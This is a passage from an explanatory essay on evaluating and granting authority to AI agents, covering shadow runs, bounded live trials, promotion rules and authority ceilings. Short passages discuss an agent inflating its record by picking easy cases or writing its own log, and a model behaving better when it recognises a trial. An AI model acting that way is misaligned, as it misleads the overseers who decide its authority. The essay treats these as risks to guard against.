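Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a much lower bound for cases where errors don't compound. It is uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is one mistake, the bound is

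uTε = 1 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mistakes

In this formula, ε is the error rate in situations the model itself creates. A shadow run can't measure that rate, because production determines every situation in the run. An agent with a 1 percent error rate in the shadow log could therefore average half a mistake per 50-step case, or many more.

The bound of 25 is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also cite an example in which each answer builds on the previous one, so an error makes all the later answers wrong until another error reverses it. With the same 1 percent error rate and 50 steps, their formula gives about 9.4 mistakes, which is still nearly 19 times as many as if the errors were isolated.

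How much errors compound depends on whether the agent can repair them. If the candidate looks up the wrong order, it may detect that the customer's name doesn't match and try again, so u is small. If it sends money to the wrong card, it may be unable to get the money back in any later step.

For some models, the performance lost by imitating an expert can grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. This holds, for example, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator uses one set of learned parameters for all steps, and its training heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. But their result concerns how many demonstrations a model needs in training. It doesn't guarantee anything about a differently trained refund agent that departs from production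 at 1 percent of steps, and Foster and colleagues accept that the quadratic bound based on such a measured error rate is correct in general.

The refund agent at least chooses from a limited set of actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when a machine chooses from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a wheel, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that is stable by itself.

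### What driving tests show

Developers of self-driving cars have measured how much this matters. In an *open-loop* test, the model's outputs don't affect its next inputs. The model is given recorded driving and outputs where to steer, but the recording continues as the original driver drove. A shadow deployment is an open-loop test with live inputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, so its outputs affect its next inputs.

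Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and tested them in a simulator called CARLA. They compared each model's average steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39, where 1 would mean that steering error predicted trip completion perfectly.

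Two of the models had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial. The second model typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake is brief, so it hardly changes the average error over a whole recording.

Testing the models in situations off the expert's path gave much better predictions. The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings of the car recovering after being pushed off course. Adding images from side-facing cameras raised it to 0.77. The refund company could do something similar offline by starting the candidate in cases that have already gone wrong, such as an order with a duplicate replacement. An ordinary shadow run would contain few such cases if production rarely makes that mistake.

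*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for recent driving systems. Across seven systems, closed-loop driving scores had little relation to the average distance between the model's planned path and the reference path in the recording. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in its table give about −0.14. In either case, seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

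NAVSIM, an open-loop test on recorded driving, did much better. It scores a plan by whether it would cause a collision, leave the road or fail to make progress. For eight systems, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop scores, and it put 25 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order. A shadow run can therefore rank candidates quite well if its outputs are scored on the right things. For refunds, those would be errors such as wrong payments and impossible delivery promises, not how closely the candidate's steps resemble production's.

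A system called SafeDrive came third in NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but Wang and colleagues say its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. They suggest that slight slowness, which has little effect on scores over NAVSIM's four-second plans, can make a car miss a green light, fall behind and eventually run out of time. This explanation is plausible but untested. Repeated closed-loop runs of the same system also vary by about five points, and SafeDrive was only seven points behind the fourth-place system, so chance may account for part of the drop.

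NAVSIM also replays the other cars exactly as recorded. If the model plans to cut in front of another car, that car keeps to its path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. Wang and colleagues argue that no open-loop measure can remove this limitation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore treats such scores as proxy evidence and recommends combining them with a closed-loop test, in which other road users react. These tests are also simulations, so they show how a system drives only to the extent that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

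### How people respond to a model

Customers, clerks and fraudsters react to a model too, and in a shadow run they are reacting to production.

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) credits Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the modern mathematical framework in 2020. The idea is older. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought performativity made economic forecasting impossible, since any authoritative forecast would change what people did. Later scholars replied that a forecast can still come true if it accounts for people's response to it, provided the response changes smoothly with the forecast.

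When publishing a forecast changes the outcome, choosing a model by its accuracy in a shadow run can mean choosing the worse one. Suppose a road has a 30-minute delay when nobody publishes a forecast. For each minute of delay in a published forecast, enough drivers take another route to cut the real delay by half a minute. A model that forecasts 30 minutes is exactly right in a shadow run, but if the city publishes its forecast, the delay falls to 15 minutes and the model is off by 15. A second model that forecasts 20 minutes is off by 10 in the shadow run but would be exactly right if published, because 30 − 20/2 = 20.

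A hidden prediction about a person changes nothing for her, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. But most models tested in shadow are meant to influence people eventually. If the refund candidate goes live and approves requests within seconds, customers may start making requests they wouldn't have bothered with before. The log can't show whether they would, because its 10,000 requests came from people who were used to the production system.

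The effect of advice also depends on whether anyone follows it. In the Dane County trial, judges' decisions matched the risk formula's recommendation in about 70 percent of hearings when they didn't see it and about 76 percent when they did. Seeing it didn't make their decisions significantly more accurate. A shadow run could have measured the 70 percent, but not how much the recommendation would change the judges' decisions or whether they would follow it in the right cases. The clot model at Vanderbilt failed partly because doctors didn't follow its advice.

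People who want to cheat the model have the strongest reason to adapt. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an input slightly to get a different decision, can be seen as a case of performative prediction. Suppose fraudsters have learned that production approves claims with a photograph of a cracked case, so their claims in the log all include one. The candidate might catch most of these claims because it checks something else, such as the age of the account. That would help at first, but after the switch fraudsters can try old accounts and keep using whatever works. During the shadow run they see only production's decisions, so they can't learn what gets past the candidate, and the company can't learn how quickly they would. The company could hire people to attack the candidate offline, but they may not think of what real fraudsters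 would try.

### When little is missing

These gaps matter much less if no decision influences the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which analyses the labels used to judge models and people, finds that selective labels are a problem only where decisions affect outcomes. Suppose the refund company tests a model that forecasts how many requests will arrive the next day, so that managers can schedule enough clerks. The company can compare the forecast with the actual count, whatever the model predicts. If the model is off by an average of 20 requests a day in shadow deployment, it should be off by about the same once managers use it, unless staffing changes how many requests arrive.

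Despite the gaps, the expert can also use the order record to answer questions about the decision itself, such as whether a refusal followed the refund policy.

If the candidate differs from production on only 20 of the 10,000 requests, and the same decision has the same result whichever system makes it, the candidate's rate of cases closed without complaint must lie within a range 0.2 percentage points wide. That is precise enough for most purposes, unless those 20 requests include the largest refunds.

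## What a bounded real effect is and what it shows

The shadow run showed only that between 88 and 93 percent of the refund candidate's cases would close without a complaint. To get a better estimate, the company has to let the candidate decide some real requests, and it can limit the damage by starting with a few requests for small refunds.

A *bounded real effect* is an external effect that meets four conditions:

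- The model's output changes something outside the test.
- The company has set limits beforehand on the kind, size, number and duration of the model's actions.
- Someone checks the results using records that the model didn't write.
- A rule says when to stop, and a particular person or program has the authority to stop the trial.

"Bounded real effect" isn't an established term. Most sources refer to a canary release, or to narrow, reversible action. A canary release doesn't always meet the definition. For example, engineers might send 1 percent of requests to a new model and watch only for crashes, without checking whether customers got the right amount of money.

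*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* describes such limits in detail. It sets out a procedure for deciding which changes to keep when agents propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. In the live stage, the company can limit the share of requests, the users, the tools, the number of tool calls, the data, the running time and the budget. The agent must not change itself during this stage, because otherwise the company would be watching a different system from the one it tested.

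Before the live stage, the procedure compares the changed agent with the current one on fresh cases. It also checks the automatic grader against a more reliable reference, such as blinded human marking. In a simulation, harmful changes lowered an agent's true score by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the grader overstated every change's benefit by 0.25. A procedure that used the grader's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the procedure that corrected for the grader's error accepted none.

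The correction works only if the cases used to check the grader are representative. When those cases gave an estimated error of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the corrected procedure accepted a harmful change in all 3,000 runs. The paper reports no test on a real agent, but the failure is still a good reason to include a live stage, since a company seldom knows how representative its test cases are.

### Shadow outputs, sandboxes and drafts

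Suppose the candidate model approves a $15 refund for a broken phone case. What the company can learn depends on what the approval triggers.

| Arrangement | What happens to the $15 | What the company can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow output | The approval goes into a log | Whether the decision followed the policy |
| Action in a sandbox | A copy of the payment system records a refund | Whether the model uses its tools correctly |
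| Draft that a person approves | A clerk pays, changes or rejects the proposal | How well the model and the clerk do together |
| Bounded real effect | The customer gets the money | Whether the payment arrives and how she responds |

Even a realistic sandbox can leave out things that matter. According to *Screen Before You Serve*, Nubank's simulations did not test the bank's real systems, their delays or any side effects. The simulated customers also wrote too much compared with real ones. The customer wrote no more than 50 words in 89 percent of real conversations, compared with 22 percent of simulated ones.

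If the clerk fixes every bad draft, the company learns that she and the model work well together, but not what the model would do alone. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week trial at Alibaba of an AI assistant for 5,940 newly hired customer service workers. Alibaba randomly chose which workers got the assistant and compared them with those who didn't. The trial covered about 2.56 million chats, so keeping a person in charge of each case doesn't make a trial small. A company that wants both human control and a small trial has to arrange them separately.

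### Two hundred refunds a day

The refund company limits its trial to requests for $20 or less. Each day it randomly assigns 200 of these requests to the candidate and 200 to the production system. The payment software rejects any payment above $20 from the candidate.

The company should assign each customer, rather than each request, to either the candidate or production. Google warns that a canary's answer to one request may change what the same user sends next, and that the next request may go to the old system. If the candidate refuses a customer's request and production receives her angry second message, production gets a harder case because of the candidate's refusal.

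Both systems also need to run over the same days. Google considers it risky to compare results before and after a switch, because behaviour changes over time even without one.

To choose the length of the trial, the company has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. Suppose 91.5 percent of production's cases close without a complaint, as in the shadow run, and the company wants to notice if the candidate's rate is only 89.5 percent. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

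n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.915 and p₂ is 0.895. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent if the systems are equally good. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80 percent, meaning that if the two-point fall is real, the trial will detect it four times out of five. The result is

n = 7.85 × (0.0778 + 0.0940) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,370

At 200 a day, this takes 17 days, and the company then has to wait for late complaints. The candidate can pay out at most 3,370 × $20 = $67,400. The extra cost is smaller because production would have paid many of these customers anyway. If production approves 60 percent of requests, the candidate could add at most about $27,000.

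The trial would measure the difference between the systems to within about 1.4 percentage points either way, a range of about 2.8 points, whereas the shadow run left a range of five points. But the trial would include only small requests, so it would exclude the customer with the $60 headphones and could not show whether the candidate handles expensive goods worse than cheap ones.

A much smaller trial might be enough if the company runs both systems on every request and randomises only the requests on which they disagree. In the shadow run, 5 percent of requests were disputed, and 70 percent of those closed without a complaint under production. For the candidate's overall rate to be two points lower, its rate on the disputed requests would have to be 30 percent. The formula then gives about 21 disputed cases per group, and the company would collect them in two or three days. The formula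 is only approximate with so few cases. Like the bounds from the shadow run, this smaller trial assumes that the same decision has the same result whichever system makes it.

### What the cap leaves out

The $20 cap limits what the company pays, but it doesn't limit refusals, which cost the company nothing at the time. A broken candidate could refuse all 3,370 requests without reaching the cap. Each customer with a valid claim would lose up to $20, and some would stop buying from the shop, which could cost the company far more than the refund.

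Even a much milder fault does some harm. If the candidate's true rate is 89.5 percent, about 67 more cases than usual will end in a complaint before the trial ends.

The company therefore needs a separate limit on refusals. If production refuses 80 of its 200 requests on an average day, the company could stop the trial if the candidate refuses more than 104 in a day. A candidate with the same refusal rate as production would set off this rule by chance in well under 1 percent of trials. The rule wouldn't catch a candidate that refuses the wrong people at the usual rate.

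To protect those customers, a clerk can reread each refusal within a day and pay anyone the candidate wrongly refused. She has to do the same for the production system's refusals, or her corrections will make the candidate look better than it is. The trial then measures how each system performs with a clerk correcting its refusals, so the log should also keep the original decisions.

Some events should stop the trial at once, such as a payment that matches no logged decision. Complaint rates take longer to judge. If the team tests them for a significant difference every day and stops at the first one, the chance of a false alarm over 17 days rises from 5 percent to more than 20 percent. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends either statistical methods designed for repeated checks or fixed operating limits, like the one on refusals.

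### Narya

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example with unusually good measurements. Microsoft built a system called Narya for Azure, its cloud computing business. Azure rents customers *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers, and one physical server runs many of them. Narya predicts which servers are about to fail and decides what to do about them. Before Narya, Azure followed one fixed plan for every server it expected to fail.

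Narya chooses from a short list of plans that engineers wrote in advance. The plans combine a few basic steps, such as placing no new virtual machines on the server, moving the existing ones elsewhere, or restarting the server's system software while preserving the customers' machines. The engineers considered letting Narya try any combination of steps but thought this could harm customers. They also limited how many servers in one cluster Narya could close to new virtual machines at once.

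In each experiment, Narya assigned suspect servers to different plans at random. Some experiments included a plan of doing nothing, which served as the baseline. If Narya flagged a server again, it got the same plan. The researchers then counted interruptions to customers' virtual machines for 10 to 30 days, including those on the servers to which Narya had moved the machines. They started counting when Narya made its decision, not when the action began, so that failures during the wait would count against a slow plan.

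Microsoft estimates that, across nine experiments in March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions by 26 percent compared with the old plan. It estimates that always choosing the best action in hindsight would have reduced them by 35 percent. Both estimates project the results of the tested groups onto all the affected servers.

The experiments often contradicted the engineers' expectations. In one live experiment, moving customers' machines off servers that reported a certain disk controller error made little difference at first, because most of the servers failed too quickly or their disks were already too damaged. The change had seemed an obvious improvement because 85 percent of such servers failed within a week. The benefit became statistically clear only after months of the 140-day experiment, and it came mostly from keeping new machines off the bad servers.

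After a few successful offline tests, the engineers next tried the restart on servers with the same error. Narya attempted it on 51 servers, and it never worked because the servers failed the checks required before a restart. A shadow log would have contained 51 reasonable-looking decisions to restart. Running only the checks might have exposed the problem more easily, if someone had thought to do it.

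Narya's experiments also show how long it can take to gather live evidence. The median experiment took 29.5 days to identify the best action and the fastest took 12, while two never produced a clear winner. The best action could change as well. For one kind of timeout, doing nothing seemed better until late March 2020, when moving the machines became consistently better, though Levy and colleagues don't know why.

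Some of Narya's decisions harmed customers in ways that its count of interruptions missed. Microsoft responded by also monitoring customers' support tickets. The refund company could have the same problem if it counted only complaints, because it would miss customers who leave without complaining.

Live randomisation also makes the log more useful. Because Narya recorded the probability of each action it took, the researchers could use the inverse-propensity method to estimate the results of choosing actions differently. They estimated that an adaptive method, which shifts towards better actions as results arrive, would have reduced interruptions by another 14 percent during the experiments of February and March 2020.

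According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, a larger system that builds on Narya has been running since 2024 and has cut reboots further, by more than 36 percent. This is the company's own claim, and it comes without the experimental detail that makes the Narya figures persuasive.

### Live tests of customer service agents

Companies have now published similar measurements for language model agents. *Screen Before You Serve* reports two live comparisons at Nubank of agents that answer questions about bank cards. In the first, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with a new agent than with the old one. The new agent's net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would advise against it, was 36.7 points higher. But the new agent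 also handled a wider range of requests, so the trial can't show which change pleased customers.

The second comparison is cleaner because Nubank replaced the language model inside the agent. The share of customers who finished without a human rose by 8.8 points, and the net promoter score didn't clearly change. Results from the earlier simulations were mixed. The new model was better at completing conversations, but it failed to look up information properly in 35 percent of them, compared with 2 percent for the old model. Nubank adjusted the prompt before the live test, where it could measure how the new model performed with real customers, which was unclear from the simulations.

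The choice of comparison matters too. An earlier Nubank paper, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), reports that an improved agent for overdue loans raised customer satisfaction by 40 points, but satisfaction was still 23.6 points lower than with expert human staff. A test against only the previous version would not have shown that gap.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports Alibaba's trial of an agent that could run whole customer service chats. The trial took place in August 2024, so the model was much weaker than current ones. Alibaba limited the agent to standard problems, had a human worker supervise every chat and take over when needed, and gave the agent to only 302 of the 647 workers, chosen at random, during the 17 days.

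In the chats that the agent was allowed to take, the average duration fell by 16.8 percent, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within a week. But their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The agent finished only 35 percent of its chats without a person taking over. Ratings for those chats were 0.86 points lower than for similar chats that people handled, again with no clear difference in repeat contacts. This second comparison is weaker because it relies on matching rather than random assignment. It still suggests that customers got their problems solved but disliked the experience, which a shadow run couldn't have shown.

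The trial also affected chats that the agent was not involved in. Workers with the agent handled their other customers slightly faster, and those customers' ratings rose by 0.09. The researchers attribute this to workers having more attention to spare.

Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers on 1 September, the day after the trial ended. Customers from the last week of August still had time to return with the same problem, so the company couldn't have had the full results. A company should leave time to read a trial's full results before making a decision that depends on them.

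### Why switching back is not enough

If the refund trial goes badly, the company can switch all new requests back to the production model within seconds. But this doesn't undo payments or emails that have already gone out, just as stopping a shadow run doesn't undo a leak from it.

The company needs *compensating actions* to deal with past decisions. These are new actions meant to make up for old ones. It can pay a customer whom the candidate wrongly refused and apologise to her, but she may already have bought a replacement elsewhere. It can ask for a mistaken $20 back, though collecting it would probably take staff time and goodwill worth more than $20. It can send a correction after an email with a false delivery date. But if the candidate has emailed one customer's address to another, the company can't make the address private again by sending a second message.

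The candidate can also keep influencing production after the switch. If it marked a customer's record "suspected fraud" during the trial, production, which reads the same record, may refuse her next request. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests restoring a snapshot of an agent's memory or using changes that engineers can reverse. Restoring a snapshot of a shared customer record would also erase everything production had written since. Labeling each entry with the model that wrote it is safer, because staff can then find and correct only the candidate's entries.

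The same paper recommends testing the recovery procedure and identifying irreversible actions before switching the candidate on. The refund company should also set aside money and staff for compensation. Otherwise, customers will bear the losses from the trial's mistakes, even if payments are limited.

### Objections

Small trials usually miss rare disasters. If the candidate makes no serious error in 3,370 cases, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 0.09 percent on its error rate, or about 890 errors a year at a million requests a year. A longer trial would lower this figure only slowly. The limits are a better answer because they protect customers even from some disasters that no one has observed. If the payment software refuses anything above $20, the candidate can't send $6,000, however rare the fault that would cause it to try. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated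 Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* similarly recommends separate hard limits for catastrophic events, because they barely affect an average score. But this protection ends when the company raises the cap, and a clean record below $20 is little evidence of how the candidate would handle larger payments.

A trial can also be too small to reveal how decisions affect each other. Two hundred refunds a day won't strain the warehouse or attract professional fraudsters. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, and recommends enlarging a canary in stages. The refund company could instead give the candidate all the requests in one region, so that its decisions all draw on the same stock. The results would then be less precise, because customers in one region are affected by the same events, such as a courier strike. Neither method fully reproduces a general release,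 so the company should keep its stopping rules in place after the release.

Some actions are neither small nor reversible. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* says that for agents that modify records or trigger outside processes, a shadow run or human approval may be more suitable than live execution. A delay can make some of these actions reversible. The company could hide an account for 30 days before deleting it, or hold each email for an hour before sending it. If no such change is possible, a bounded trial isn't available, and a person should keep making the decision unless other evidence is very strong.

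The people affected may not have agreed to take part. In some of Narya's experiments, Microsoft left customers' virtual machines on servers it expected to fail, to measure whether intervening helped. On 25 April 2020, cascading failures caused 106 interruptions on one such server. The refund customers likewise don't know that a new model is deciding their requests.

One reply is that customers never agreed to the existing system's mistakes either. The expert judged production wrong on 800 of the 10,000 shadowed requests. Releasing the candidate to everyone at once would also expose far more people than a trial does. This is a convincing reason to run a trial before a release, but it doesn't show that customers should bear any risk for a model the company doesn't need. Consent also matters less for a $20 refund with a quick appeal than for a medical treatment, because the stakes are lower.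 The refund company can tell customers that an automated system is deciding, let them choose a clerk instead, and repay any losses promptly. If many choose the clerk, the results will apply only to customers who were willing to deal with the model.

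## When evidence justifies giving a model authority

Suppose the refund company's trial goes well. The candidate's cases close without a complaint about as often as production's, and nothing sets off a stopping rule. The company now has to decide whether to *promote* the candidate, which means giving it more authority. It could let the candidate decide every refund up to $20, raise the limit to $100, or leave production in charge.

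### Is live evidence necessary, and is it enough?

The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* concludes that a system should get more authority only when an evaluation has shown good results and acceptable side effects at that same level of authority. The argument for this view can be set out as follows:

1. A company is justified in giving a model authority over a kind of action only if it has good reason to expect acceptable results.
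2. The results depend partly on what happens after the model's decisions take effect.
3. Only real actions of that kind can show what happens then.
4. Therefore, a company needs evidence from real actions of that kind before it gives a model authority over them.

Premise 2 doesn't hold for every job. A forecast of tomorrow's refund requests doesn't change how many arrive, so a shadow run can measure its accuracy.

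Premise 3 is too strong, because other evidence can limit what the results might be. For instance, when the two systems rarely disagree, the bounds described earlier confine the complaint rate to a narrow range. Live evidence is necessary when the remaining range includes results the company couldn't accept. The shadow run didn't rule out that the refund candidate was 3.5 points worse than production, so a company that couldn't accept that difference needed a trial.

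Taken literally, the conclusion would also stop any model from ever acting, since no live evidence can exist before the first live action. A bounded trial avoids this problem by separating the kind of authority from the amount. The candidate has real authority to pay customers, but only small sums to a few of them. The shadow run has to justify only this limited authority, and the trial can then justify more.

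Live evidence isn't sufficient either. A limited trial on small refunds is weak evidence about large ones and about how fraudsters would adapt. A model that recognised the trial might also behave better during it than afterwards. Somebody also has to decide how many wrongly refused customers the company should tolerate, preferably before seeing the results, because the trial can't determine that.

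### Grading the evidence

The survey covers AI systems that help run online services, for example by diagnosing outages. It grades the evidence for each system from E0 to E4.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Equivalent for the refund candidate |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An untested design | A plan for the model |
| E1 | A benchmark or deliberately introduced faults | Decisions on invented requests |
| E2 | Replay of past production cases | Decisions on last year's requests |
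| E3 | A user study, shadow run or deployed component | The shadow run on 10,000 requests |
| E4 | A controlled live comparison of results and side effects | The trial on 200 requests a day |

The E3 grade is too broad. The survey describes it as showing that people use a system but not that results improved, which fits a deployed tool but not a shadow model, whose outputs nobody uses. A draft that a clerk reads and a shadow decision that is only logged would get the same grade, although only the draft can affect a customer. A company using these grades should record which kind of E3 evidence it has.

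The survey also orders tests in stages, from stored data through replay, a sandbox and a shadow run to a canary release. Its main rule is that claims about a system must not go beyond what the highest stage of testing supports. The refund company's shadow run supports the claim that the candidate decided 93 percent of live requests correctly, as judged by the expert, but not a claim about how many customers would complain. The lower stages remain useful after a live trial, since a replay can include rare cases that didn't arise in 17 days.

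The rule applies to each component separately. RCACopilot, a system for explaining outages, had a data collector that was already working in production. That doesn't justify a higher grade for the language model's diagnoses if researchers tested them only on past incidents. Similarly, even if a refund agent's order lookup has worked for years, that is no evidence about the agent's refund decisions.

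The survey then compares evidence with authority for 22 systems based on language models, from a literature search that ended in August 2026.

| Level | What the system may do | Number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Score or rank data it receives | 0 |
| L1 | Summarise, explain and recommend | 14 |
| L2 | Choose what to look up, but change nothing | 6 |
| L3 | Carry out an action after a person approves it | 0 |
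| L4 | Carry out reversible actions of a kind approved in advance | 2 |

Only the two systems at L4 could change anything by themselves, and neither had E4 evidence. Nissist carries out the troubleshooting-guide steps that its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Its evidence is a study with 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs cloud services and can undo its changes, but researchers have tested it only on interactive benchmarks. The only E4 result the survey found in the wider literature is for Narya, Microsoft's older system for handling failing servers.

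These figures show that published evidence is weakest where authority is greatest. That doesn't show companies are granting authority recklessly, because the survey records the authority each system had when researchers tested it, and STRATUS had its authority in a test environment. Companies may also have results they haven't published. According to the survey, the evidence is weak because testing a real action exposes the live service to the errors being studied. Narya's engineers dealt with this risk by keeping the list of actions short. Nubank and Alibaba have also run controlled live tests of customer service agents, so such evidence can be obtained for language models.

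### Rules for promotion

*MetaRoute-Bench* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) proposes four stages for introducing a program that chooses an agent's next step, such as using a tool or checking an answer. The company first replays past cases. It then uses a shadow run to estimate how often the new program disagrees with the current one and what its choices would cost. Next, it lets the program handle low-risk tasks under hard limits on cost and delay, with the old rules and a person as fallbacks. Finally, it runs a randomised comparison or a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which groups switch to the new system one after another. The stepped-wedge design suits a company that intends to switch everyone eventually but can choose the order.

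Vidra and colleagues want the company to set its criteria before testing, such as a minimum success rate and a maximum cost per success. They also want separate results for each type of work, because a good average can hide one type that got worse. Their results come entirely from simulated tasks, on which their preferred program succeeded 79.4 percent of the time and a simple fixed rule 76.7 percent. They accept that these results don't show readiness for deployment.

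A minimum success rate is only useful if the company also decides how sure it needs to be. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for this. They judge an agent together with the people who check its work. The agent gives an answer and a confidence, the company accepts confident answers automatically, and a person reviews the others. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

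R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the accuracy of the reviewed cases.

For example, the refund candidate is right on 93 percent of all requests. Suppose it is right on 96 percent of the 80 percent of requests it is most confident about, and that clerks are right on 98 percent of the rest. Then R = 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 96.4 percent.

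Chatrath and colleagues choose the confidence threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on a separate set. The arrangement qualifies only if the lower confidence bound for R reaches the target. If the refund company's target is 95 percent and it observes 96.4 percent on 1,000 new cases, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound is about 95.3 percent, so the arrangement qualifies. With the same rate on 300 cases, the bound is about 94 percent, so it doesn't qualify. The company must then test any adjusted threshold on new cases, because reusing the same ones would fit the threshold to the test.

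The procedure can distinguish between agents with similar accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues compared 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' records. Without human review, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent correctly. To qualify at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6 percent. An agent needs less review if its confidence better predicts which of its answers are wrong.

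All of these cases came from past records. That is a smaller weakness than it would be for refunds, because a typical question was whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and the agent's answer couldn't change that. A similar test of the refund candidate could show whether it followed the policy, but not how customers would respond. If a company has assumed rather than measured its reviewers' accuracy, Chatrath and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest accuracy at which the arrangement still qualifies. With the averages in the refund example, the clerks would have to be right at least 91 percent of the time.

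### Counting corrections

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) bases decisions to give an agent more authority on how often people correct its work. Each skill has its own level of authority, so an agent might handle refunds independently while a person still approves its emails. The agent first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts independently.

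The main measure is the correction rate over a batch of consecutive outputs, W:

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x)

Here |W| is the number of outputs in the batch, and c(x) is 1 if a person corrected output x and 0 if not. After the observation stage, promotion to each higher level requires the latest correction rate to be below a fixed limit and lower than the rate three batches earlier. If the company has a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then authorise the promotion, and the software records the authorisation.

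Suppose clerks correct 8, 6, 4 and 2 drafts in four successive batches of 100, and the limit is 3 percent. The latest rate is 2 percent, which is below both the limit and the original 8 percent, so the agent is eligible.

Requiring an agent's correction rate to improve before promotion would block an agent that never needed a correction, because its rate can't fall below zero. An agent with a steady rate of 2 percent would pass only when chance made its latest batch look better than the earlier one. The fixed limit already excludes bad agents, so a company could drop the improvement requirement once an agent is comfortably below the limit.

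A more serious problem is that the rate also falls when reviewers stop paying attention. Suppose 10 percent of the agent's drafts are wrong, and this share doesn't change. At first the clerks catch 80 percent of the errors and correct 8 drafts in 100. After a few weeks of mostly good drafts, they catch only 20 percent and correct 2 in 100. The agent is now eligible for promotion even though it hasn't improved.

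Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and recommend testing reviewers with planted errors. The company could, for example, add 50 drafts with known mistakes to the clerks' queue and block them from reaching customers. If the clerks catch 10 of the 50, they are catching about 20 percent of errors, so a correction rate of 2 percent implies a true error rate of about 10 percent. The planted mistakes need to be about as hard to notice as the agent's own.

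The correction rate becomes less informative once the agent works independently, because people then intervene only in exceptional cases. An uncorrected output may be one that nobody read, so clerks should keep reviewing a random sample. The paper doesn't test whether this rule promotes the right agents. Its small pilot tested how the agent learned a professional's methods and how it recovered when the topics changed. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and a language model as the judge.

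### A limit that good results can't raise

All of these rules let a good record lead to more authority. This is risky if the agent can influence its own record, for example by choosing easy cases or writing the log that people use to judge it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, address this risk by setting a fixed limit on the authority an agent can earn.

In their model, the person who grants authority sets a ceiling, B, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. If P′ is the authority that someone proposes to give it at a certain time, the authority it gets is

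P = P′ ∩ B

The model gets only the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. Its authority can shrink at any time, and it can grow within the ceiling if the evidence meets conditions set in the grant. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

The refund company might set the ceiling at $100 and start the candidate with a limit of $20. If the results are good, the company could raise that limit to $50 and later to $100. The payment software would reject any refund above $100, however good the candidate's record.

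Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if every action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter, the monitor never underestimates what an action will do, and any agent that the first one delegates to stays within the same ceiling. These conditions are demanding, and they report no measurements. The proof also doesn't show that actions below the ceiling are good. A model that had behaved well only to gain authority could still send many wrong $100 refunds, so the ceiling should also cover the daily total.

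The ceiling limits the company's payment losses to an amount it agreed to in advance, even if the promotion evidence turns out to be misleading, so the evidence doesn't have to rule out larger payment losses. The company should therefore set the ceiling by what it can afford to lose, and use the record to decide how much authority to give the model below that.

### Leaving shadow without a prior trial

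Requiring a live trial before every promotion can also keep a useful tool in shadow indefinitely while its developers wait for better evidence. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* reports that this had happened to some of the developer's earlier safeguards. The paper is about the checker described earlier, which looks for plausible but false content in a language model's output. That checker went from shadow to live use on the basis of shadow evidence.

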